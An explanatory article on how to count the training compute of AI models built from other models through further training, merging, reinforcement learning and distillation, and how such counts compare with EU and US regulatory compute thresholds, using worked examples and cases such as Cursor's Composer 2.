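# Counting the compute behind AI models built from other models

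## What training compute measures and why laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers and regulators count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Since 2023, governments in the European Union and the United States have used training compute to identify AI models that need closer oversight. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law presumes risk or imposes duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous capabilities.

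Training compute is easy to add up for a model that one developer trains once, from scratch. But developers also build new models from existing ones by training them further, enlarging them, or using their outputs to train a new model. Anyone comparing such a model with a legal threshold must first decide how much of the earlier compute to count, and laws differ on this.

### From parameters to operations

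A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed structure that combines them with an input to produce an output. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, software runs text through the model to predict each next token, a step called the forward pass. The software then compares the predictions with the actual tokens. In the backward pass, it works back through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. It then adjusts the parameters slightly. A large training run repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens.

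In the forward pass, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the backward pass at about twice that, or 4 FLOP. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

FLOP is a quantity of computation, and it relates to FLOP per second, the speed of a chip, as distance does to speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds* (a different work with the same main title), give the example of an Nvidia A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same rate, one A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

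### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. One starts from the design of the model. For a dense transformer, the standard type of language model in which every parameter works on every token, the estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. An invented model, called Base from here on, shows the scale. Base has 70 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so it cost 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

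D counts every token processed, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer passes 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. The formula leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text a model handles at once, but this omission is small for ordinary lengths. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. A fuller formula would be necessary if developers came to train mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

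The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reached. Utilisation is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. Suppose the developer of Base ran 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, for 45 days at 40% utilisation. The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same total as before. H must be the peak speed for the number format used, since the same chip runs about twice as fast when the format has half as many bits.

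The first formula needs a correction for models whose designers split parts of the network into parallel blocks called experts. Each token passes through only a few experts, so the parameters that process it, called the active parameters, can be a small fraction of the total. Erben and colleagues enter only the active parameters, because the others do no computation for that token. For a model with 300 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active, trained on 10 trillion tokens, the right estimate is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Entering all 300 billion would give 1.8 × 10^25, which is ten times too much and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold for the most capable models. The Commission's guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they offer the formula only for dense models. The chip-based method needs no such correction, because idle experts take up no chip time.

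Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 estimates and found an average difference of about 1.4 times, with a standard deviation of 0.68. That difference is tolerable when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it matters for a model close to a threshold. The Commission lets a provider choose any method whose result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, but two careful estimates of the same run can differ by more than that.

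Chip records cover everything that ran on the developer's own machines, whatever the technique, and a cloud company can check them without seeing the model's design. But it is hard to use them to separate techniques that ran on the same chips, and they omit work done on other machines, such as those of another company whose model supplied training material. The parameter formula gives a separate estimate for each stage, but only if the developer discloses model sizes and token counts, which many developers treat as trade secrets. An auditor will often need both methods for a model built from other models.

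### Why lawmakers chose compute

The link between compute and capability comes from scaling laws. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that a model's loss (the error in its predictions) falls smoothly and predictably as compute, parameters and data grow. Heim and Koessler cite work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, among others. Lower loss generally goes with greater ability at practical tasks, but this relation is rougher. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that scores then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Scaling laws are also specific to the training methods used. Better methods reach the same loss with less compute, and the article cites estimates that such improvements are equivalent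 to doubling the compute budget about every nine months.

Heim and Koessler make the best-known case for compute thresholds, based on this correlation and some practical advantages. Compute is a single number that a developer can work out at little cost. The developer can also estimate it before training starts, because runs that use thousands of chips for weeks are planned in advance. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training as well as before release, while test scores come too late for precautions during training. Outside parties such as cloud companies can check the figure. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms and universities. On a rather optimistic assumption about chip rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26.

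They also argue that a developer cannot easily get round a compute threshold, because using less compute generally yields a less capable model. They limit this claim to "a given model architecture and training algorithm", and it is strongest for models trained from scratch. A developer who starts from a trained model benefits from the compute already used to train it, and may reach a high level of capability with a small new run. Erben and colleagues say compute thresholds could fail altogether if companies stopped training larger models and kept improving old ones with techniques that need little compute, because capability would then rise while total compute barely increased. In 2025, they saw no sign of this in the data, which showed the compute of notable models growing four- to five-fold a year.

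Both works treat compute as a way to select models for attention, not as a measure of danger. Compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter, separating the few models that deserve attention from the many that almost certainly do not. Crossing it should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and the test results should then determine which safeguards a developer must keep. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a count of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their systemic risks. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models, and they point out that the Commission can still designate a model that falls below it.

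Researchers disagree about whether compute picks out the right models well enough to serve as even a crude filter. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found a clear lack of consensus in the literature. Some authors support compute thresholds if regulators apply them well, Sara Hooker rejects them as a poor proxy for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that the thresholds stay fixed while the compute of leading models doubles about every six months, and that regulators rely on figures reported by the developers themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) focuses mainly on what happens after training, but still calls thresholds a useful pre-screen.

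### The thresholds

The lowest of three recurring thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines. A model trained with more compute than this normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must then provide documentation and have a copyright policy. The Commission chose the figure because it is typical of models with about a billion parameters and a large amount of training data.

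The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) counted around 20 models that appeared to exceed the threshold at the end of 2024.

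President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the highest threshold, 10^26 operations, in October 2023 as a trigger for reporting to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's Senate Bill 1047 used the same threshold, but the governor vetoed the bill. The threshold still appears in US state laws.

Base's training compute is 63 times the first of these thresholds. The second threshold is about 1.6 times Base's compute, and the third is about 16 times Base's compute.

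These comparisons need a rule for which operations to count, and no general standard exists. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first run that gives a model its general abilities, while the EU AI Act also counts later stages. For a model that wasn't built from other models, the choice often makes little difference, because pre-training usually accounts for most of the total.

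### When one model comes from another

A threshold is easiest to apply when one model comes from one training run, because the run has a start, an end and an owner, and its total compute can be attributed to that model. The European Commission acknowledges that distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an older one, and techniques such as merging the weights of several models make it difficult to say where one model stops and another begins. Erben and colleagues find that the term "training run" is similarly difficult to apply as developers move to continuous training in many stages.

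The lineage of a model built from other models is the set of earlier models whose weights it took or whose outputs it learned from, along with the links between them. A weight link joins two models when the later one starts from the earlier one's parameters, either copied unchanged or rearranged into a larger network. An output link joins them when the later model learns from the earlier one's outputs, such as its written answers or the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens. An output link transfers no parameters, and the two models may differ in size and design. A model can have both kinds of link, for instance when a developer takes one model's weights and trains them on another's answers.

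Base has three descendants, which between them show both kinds of link:

```
Base   70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
  |
  |==== weights ====>  Further-trained   same size, more training
  |
  |==== weights ====>  Enlarged          more parameters, then more training
  |
  |---- outputs ---->  Distilled         new weights, trained to imitate Base
```

Fresh compute is the compute a developer uses to make a model from what already exists. Inherited compute is the compute anyone used earlier to make the models whose weights the new model starts from. Further-trained and Enlarged each inherit the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of Base. If the developer of Further-trained adds more than 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the total exceeds 10^25, even if neither run does alone. In that case, the model would be below the threshold under a rule that counts only fresh compute, but above it under a rule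 that adds up the compute of the whole weight lineage.

Distilled inherits nothing in this sense because none of Base's weights went into it. But its developer may not have been able to make it without Base, and Base had to run, perhaps on another company's machines, to produce the outputs Distilled learned from. Whether any of that compute counts depends on the law. How much it helped is a separate question. One way to answer it is with adjusted compute, the amount of compute that training from scratch would have needed to reach the same performance.

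## Counting compute when a trained model is trained further or merged

Further training adjusts a trained model's existing weights and leaves its size unchanged. Each new token still takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter, so the formula for training from scratch also gives the compute added by continued pretraining and fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the count must also include the compute the model uses to generate the material it learns from. Merging, which averages the weights of several trained models, needs almost no training compute.

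### How further training works

To train a model further, a developer first loads a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. The original training software also kept running averages of its recent adjustments to the weights, which it used to set the size of the next ones. A developer continuing its own run can load these averages too. Companies that publish a model's weights usually leave the averages out, so other developers have to rebuild them over the first steps of training.

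The developer must also reset the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Most training runs end with a very low rate so that the model settles, but at that rate it would learn new material slowly. The developer therefore raises the rate at the start of the new run and then gradually lowers it. The model's predictions often get worse at first, so some of the new compute goes into recovering lost performance.

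Training on new material can also overwrite old abilities, a problem known as forgetting. A common remedy is to mix some of the original training data, or similar text, into the new data. These tokens take as much compute to train on as new ones, so they count towards D too.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a US company that makes programming tools, built its commercial model Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Cursor first continued the pretraining on mostly code, using most of that stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens. It then trained the model briefly on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, fine-tuned it on selected coding tasks, and finally applied reinforcement learning.

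In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores them. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the compute into three parts:

C_total = C_search + C_learning + C_reward

Here C_search is the compute for generating attempts, C_learning the compute for updating the weights, and C_reward the compute for scoring. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes the usual 6. If a second model of the same size scores the attempts, its forward pass over each token adds another 2. The total is 10 FLOP per active parameter per generated token, and counting only the updates would cover 60% of it. These proportions change if a simple program checks the answers, which takes hardly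 any compute, or if the developer discards many attempts before updating the weights, which raises generation's share of the compute.

Counting from chip time includes all three parts, but the count is accurate only if the auditor uses the right utilisation. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, applying the pretraining figure to reinforcement learning would overstate the FLOP by a factor of two.

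The chips may also belong to several companies. For Composer 2, Cursor updated the weights on its training cluster while the cloud company Fireworks AI generated the attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. Cursor also used 4-bit numbers for the forward pass through the model's experts and 8-bit numbers for the backward pass. A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, so no single value of H fits the whole run.

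### Merging trained models

The simplest merge is a weighted average. For two models with the same structure, the developer computes each new weight as

W_merged = a × W_1 + (1 − a) × W_2

where a is a number between 0 and 1. This takes two multiplications and one addition per parameter. Merging two versions of Base therefore costs 3 × 70 billion, or 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP, which is half of what it takes to train Base on a single token.

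Finding a good value of a takes more compute, because the developer has to test the candidates. Suppose the developer tries 50 merges and runs each on 10 million tokens of test questions. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 7 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/90,000 of Base's training compute.

Merging works best when the models started from the same checkpoint and haven't moved far from it. Their weights then still play matching roles, so averaging them can keep some of what each model learned. Models of different shapes can't be averaged this way. Two models of the same shape trained separately from scratch usually merge badly, because each orders its internal features differently and the average mixes unrelated ones. Even versions of the same base can fail to merge if long training has pulled their weights in conflicting directions. A developer can sometimes repair a poor merge with further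 training, and the compute used for that training is added to the count as usual.

Merging models takes close to zero new compute, however capable the resulting model is. Nearly all the compute behind it was used to train its parent models, and a regulator would need those models' records to count it.

### What further training buys

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, published an account of reasoning training with writers from Google DeepMind. Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, mainly with reinforcement learning. Epoch compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch estimates that the extra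 training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of additional pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

Both the shared base and the compute figure are Epoch's best guesses. The comparison also overstates the effect of training alone, because o1-high generates much more text before it answers, which takes extra compute each time someone uses the model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison, since both scores come from one training run. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch estimates that those steps used one fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining.

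All three tests have questions with a single correct answer, which suits reinforcement learning particularly well. The score gain from a given amount of compute is also unlikely to stay fixed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* cautions that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that it has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

The return also depends on the starting model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, which required little enough compute that they could repeat the whole process many times. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles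 after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Results depended on pretraining in the same way for a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable. In the chess experiments, the larger models became better at solving a puzzle on the first try, but their chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries hardly changed. On hard puzzles, however, Shen and colleagues found that training brought out correct moves the model had almost never made before. Cursor reports that Composer 2's average result and its best result over several attempts both improved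 throughout training. Composer 2 was far larger than the chess models, but the evidence for it comes from Cursor's own tests of that one product.

### How large the share has become

Epoch AI says pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. By 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch expected it could soon make up most of the total. It has since done so for at least one company's models.

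Cursor announced Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning its base model, Kimi K2.5. It confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, 2026). Moonshot also confirmed it and said Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor's product page *Composer 2.5を発表* gives the share of additional training as 85%.

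| Model | Share from Kimi K2.5 | Share added by Cursor | Cursor's compute relative to the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | about 25% | about 75% | about 3 times |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% | about 5.7 times |

Cursor published these figures itself, while it was being criticised for not naming its base model or while it was promoting a product. The split for Composer 2 may also refer to chip time rather than FLOP. If it does, and Cursor's training ran at half the utilisation of Kimi's, then three quarters of the chip time would be only 60% of the FLOP, though still most of the total.

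To compare a model with a threshold, an auditor needs both the split and an absolute figure, such as the base model's training compute. If the quarter refers to FLOP, Composer 2's total is four times that of Kimi K2.5, and it exceeds 10^25 FLOP if Kimi's training took more than 2.5 × 10^24. With 32 billion active parameters, Kimi would reach 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP after about 13 trillion training tokens. Composer 2.5 would reach 10^25 FLOP if Kimi had been trained on about 8 trillion tokens.

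The extra compute clearly improved the model's coding. In Cursor's tests, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers, and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, is less certain. Cursor measured a rise from 65.1% to 73.7%, but Moonshot reported 73.0% for Kimi.

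A much smaller run can also change a model across many tasks. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built from Qwen3.5-397B, another model with openly available weights. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in chip time. The average score across 24 of the developers' tests rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. Just over half of that gain came from two tests, one of handling long documents and one of political neutrality, which is more a matter of values than of capability. The coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, even though the developers had designed the training to limit forgetting.

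Chen and colleagues estimate that the run used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, far below 10^25, using the European Commission's chip-based method. That figure counts Thomson Reuters' own training but not the compute used to train Qwen. Since Qwen has 17 billion active parameters, the new training would have used less than 15% of the base model's training compute only if Qwen's developer had trained it on more than about 30 trillion tokens.

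Leading developers also appear to reuse their own base models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a general shift after 2023 from ever-larger pretraining runs to extensive reinforcement learning on existing models. SemiAnalysis, an outside analysis firm, claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from later training alone.

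If they are right, every one of those models inherits GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The totals would still depend on which weights each run started from. o3 also inherits the compute of o1's reinforcement learning if OpenAI started it from o1's weights, but not if OpenAI went back to GPT-4o. The same question arises for Composer 2.5, which Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes as built on the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2.

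Reusing existing models may be only a stage in a company's development. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that Cursor was training its next model from scratch, using ten to twenty times as much compute as its earlier models.

### Where the 15% line comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards a US threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They wanted to separate routine adjustments from training that gives a model new abilities, and looked for the smallest increase in compute that produces a detectable improvement.

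Their data come from the 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. Pistillo and Villalobos put the standard deviation of the loss in those data at about 1%. A fall of about 2% would therefore give 95% confidence that a model had really improved. They then assume that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. If C_1 is the original compute and C_2 the compute after further training, then

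0.98 = (C_2 / C_1)^(−0.15)

C_2 / C_1 = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The model needs 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The exponent fits further training poorly, even when the developer simply continues pretraining. It describes models that grow in both size and data, while further training adds only data. It also applies only to the part of the loss that more training can remove. The Chinchilla paper's full formula includes a floor:

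L = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For Base, this gives a loss of about 1.86. Adding 15% more tokens lowers it by about 0.2%, a tenth of the change that Pistillo and Villalobos set out to detect. A 2% fall would take about eight times as many tokens as Base's original training. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate the formula well beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, but they suggest that 15% is far too low a threshold for detecting the effect of more pretraining at the same model size.

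The line looks too high for reinforcement learning. By Epoch's estimates, o1-high made its gains with less than 10% of its base model's pretraining compute. Shen and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves performance by about the same amount until gains level off. If that held over a wide enough range, going from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute would improve performance as much as going from 10% to 100%, even though the first increase is entirely below the line.

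Other kinds of fine-tuning can have large effects below it too. Pistillo and Villalobos show that three families of fine-tuned models, including Google's mathematics model Minerva, scored higher on tests with under 10% extra compute each. They also cite UL2R, a method that improved performance on practical tasks using 0.1% to 1% of pretraining compute. Loss on general text may not reflect such gains, because a model can get much better at mathematics without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

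Their practical argument for the line is stronger. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute that pretraining does, and when they wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. A line at 15% would spare regulators from tracking nearly all of them. But it would be an administrative cut-off, since the calculation behind it doesn't establish where new abilities begin.

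### The total for Further-trained

The developer of Further-trained takes Base and trains it on another 10 trillion tokens:

```
Inherited   6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12)  =  6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
Fresh       6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12)  =  4.2 × 10^24 FLOP
Total                                          1.05 × 10^25 FLOP
```

The fresh compute is two thirds of the compute used to train Base. That is well above the 15% threshold, and also above the one-third threshold the European Commission uses to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. Neither run exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but their total exceeds it by 5%.

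The margin is so small that whether the total exceeds the threshold depends on the accuracy of both figures. If Base took 10% less compute than its developer stated, the total would be 9.87 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The developer of Further-trained can measure its own run carefully and still get the total wrong, because the larger figure comes from someone else's records.

The type of training also matters. Suppose the developer spends the same 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, with a scoring model as large as Base. At 10 FLOP per parameter per token, that covers 6 trillion generated tokens. The weight updates take 2.52 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating and scoring the attempts takes the other 1.68 × 10^24. An auditor who counted only the updates would get a total of 8.82 × 10^24 and place the model below the threshold, while a full count would again give 1.05 × 10^25.

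## Counting compute when a model learns from another model's outputs

In distillation, the new model is called the student and the model it imitates is called the teacher. The student inherits no compute, but making it takes compute to run the teacher as well as to train the student, and the teacher itself took compute to train. For dense models, the total is

C = 6 × P_S × D_S + 2 × P_T × G + 6 × P_T × D_T

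Here P_S and P_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher. D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, G is the number the teacher reads or writes to produce the training material, and D_T is the number used to train the teacher. The student's developer has the records needed to calculate the first term, but it may know little about the other two if another company owns and runs the teacher.

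### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the model learns only which token came next. A student model trained on a teacher's probabilities also learns which other tokens were plausible, so it learns more from each example.

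Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name. Their version softens the probabilities with a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i. For three tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A temperature of 2 gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the less likely tokens have more influence on training. The student uses the same temperature during training and minimises

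L = −T² × Σ_i p_i(teacher) × log p_i(student)

This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The factor T² keeps the weight adjustments roughly the same size when the developer changes the temperature. Developers often add the ordinary loss on the correct answer, with a smaller coefficient. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

In one of the original experiments, a large network misread 67 handwritten digits in a test set and a smaller one misread 146. The smaller network misread 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. After they corrected a single value in that network, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits carried information about what a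 3 looks like.

For language models, the teacher usually reads the same text as the student, which takes 2 FLOP per teacher parameter per token. A developer can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for other students, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the full set for 10 trillion tokens would contain 10^18 numbers. Keeping only the most likely tokens saves space, but *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that it made the student worse unless the student also trained on the actual next tokens. The paper also found that students were best at a temperature of 1, which leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged.

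### Learning from text or from graded attempts

A developer can instead have the teacher write answers to a set of prompts and then train the student on those answers as ordinary text. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, and the two models can have different vocabularies. Developers can therefore use a commercial model that returns only text as the teacher, and they sometimes do so against the provider's wishes.

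Generating a token takes the same 2 FLOP per teacher parameter as reading one. The count must include everything the teacher generated, even if the developer discarded most of it, but it should include each generated token only once, however many times the student trains on it. If a student trains on 2.5 trillion tokens of teacher-generated text four times, D_S is 10 trillion, but G is only 2.5 trillion plus whatever the developer discarded.

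Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, unlike expensive human-written data, which takes none. A developer who buys answers from a closed model often won't know how much compute they took, so Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on context and the market price of compute. Such an estimate can be far off because a price also includes the provider's profit or loss.

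In a third form, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher grades them token by token. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, describe the usual grade for a token as

r = log p(teacher) − log p(student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.4, the grade is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gave it 0.05, the grade is −1.39. The developer needs only the teacher's probability for each token the student chose, but it must be able to get this for any text the student writes. In practice, it needs a copy of the teacher's weights or a service that returns these probabilities. Generating the text with the student adds 2 FLOP per student parameter for each token.

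| Form of distillation | Access to the teacher | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities on existing text | Probabilities of all or the most likely next tokens | 6 × P_S + 2 × P_T |
| Teacher-written text | Text only | 6 × P_S + 2 × P_T |
| Student's attempts, graded by the teacher | Probability of each token the student wrote | 8 × P_S + 2 × P_T |

The compute figures in the table apply when the developer uses each token once. Some variants take more compute. One that Bao and colleagues tested grades each token by how much reinforcement learning changed the probability the teacher assigns to it, so the developer also needs the teacher's checkpoint from before that training and has to run both versions on every attempt.

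### Kickstarting and reincarnation

Kickstarting and reincarnation come from research on agents that learn to act in games and simulations by trial and error. In kickstarting, a new agent learns a task from its own rewards, while an extra term in its loss pulls its choices towards those of a trained teacher. The method in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) adjusts itself during training so that the student can surpass the teacher by learning from rewards, which a student that only imitates doesn't have.

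Many methods fall between the two. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) sorts them by whether the teacher or the student chooses the actions, and by whether the student also learns from rewards. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) combines imitation with rewards and has the student choose the actions, because this usually produces a better student. In every case, the count includes the student's trial and error and every forward pass through the teacher.

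Reincarnation is a broader term for using previously trained agents to train a new one quickly. The term covers both copying the old agent's weights and using only its behaviour, so an auditor would have to ask which the developer did. If the developer copied weights, the new agent has inherited compute.

### When distillation saves compute

Distillation has become a common way to pretrain small language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that developers increasingly use it for the strongest of them. The most detailed evidence on what it saves comes from Busbridge and colleagues, who worked mainly at Apple. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs:

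```
L_S = L_T + L_T^(-c0) × [1 + (L_T / (d1 × L_0))^(1/f1)]^(-c1 × f1)
          × (A / P_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

A = 2243     B = 24181    α = 0.321    β = 0.637    γ = 0.764
c0 = 2.549   c1 = 522.6   f1 = 0.090   d1 = 1.315
```

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss, and L_0 is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a gap, which narrows as the student gets more parameters and tokens. The gap also depends on how the teacher's loss compares with L_0. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through their effect on the teacher's loss. The formula fits the measured losses to within about 1%.

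A better teacher can produce a worse student, because beyond some point the teacher's predictions become too hard for the student to match. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Because of it, an auditor can't use the compute that went into a teacher to judge how much the student gained from that teacher.

Whether distillation or ordinary training gives a better student for the same compute depends on which parts of the teacher's compute are counted. If the count leaves out the teacher entirely, distillation is better up to a certain budget, which is higher for larger students, and beyond it ordinary training does just as well. Distillation can still be better when the count includes running the teacher. If the count also includes training a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is better, except at very large budgets, where the two give similar results. Training a teacher can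 be worthwhile if the developer distils several students from it or also sells it as a product.

Busbridge and colleagues report moderate savings. A student with 500 million parameters reached a loss of 2.4 with about three quarters of the compute that ordinary training needs, and one with 10 billion parameters reached 2.2 with about half. They label these figures as including the teacher's training. That contradicts their finding, in the same appendix, that ordinary training always takes less compute when the teacher's training is counted. The figures probably include the compute for running the teacher but not for training it.

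Applying the formula to Base gives a rough idea of what happens at larger scale. L_0 and the teacher's loss come from the same researchers' formula for ordinary training:

L = 1.220 + (3355 / P^0.408 + 18186 / D^0.431)^0.452

This puts Base's loss at 1.66. A student with 14 billion parameters that learns from Base's probabilities on 280 billion tokens would reach a loss of about 1.87. Ordinary training would need about 730 billion tokens to reach that loss. The student's own training therefore takes 61% less compute, 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 6.1 × 10^22. But running Base over those 280 billion tokens takes another 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP, which uses up the whole saving.

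With 10 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.784 for distillation and 1.790 for ordinary training. That difference is smaller than the formula's error, yet distillation would use 2.7 times as much compute as ordinary training when the compute for running Base is included. Base is much larger than any model in the experiments and was trained on far more text, so these results are only indicative. They agree with the measured pattern that distillation helps most when the student sees relatively little text.

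### Distilled reasoning models

Since 2025, much of the interest in distillation has been in reasoning, where a smaller model trains on the written-out reasoning of a teacher that has learned to work through problems. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that these texts are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers, which multiplies the compute needed both to generate them and to train on them.

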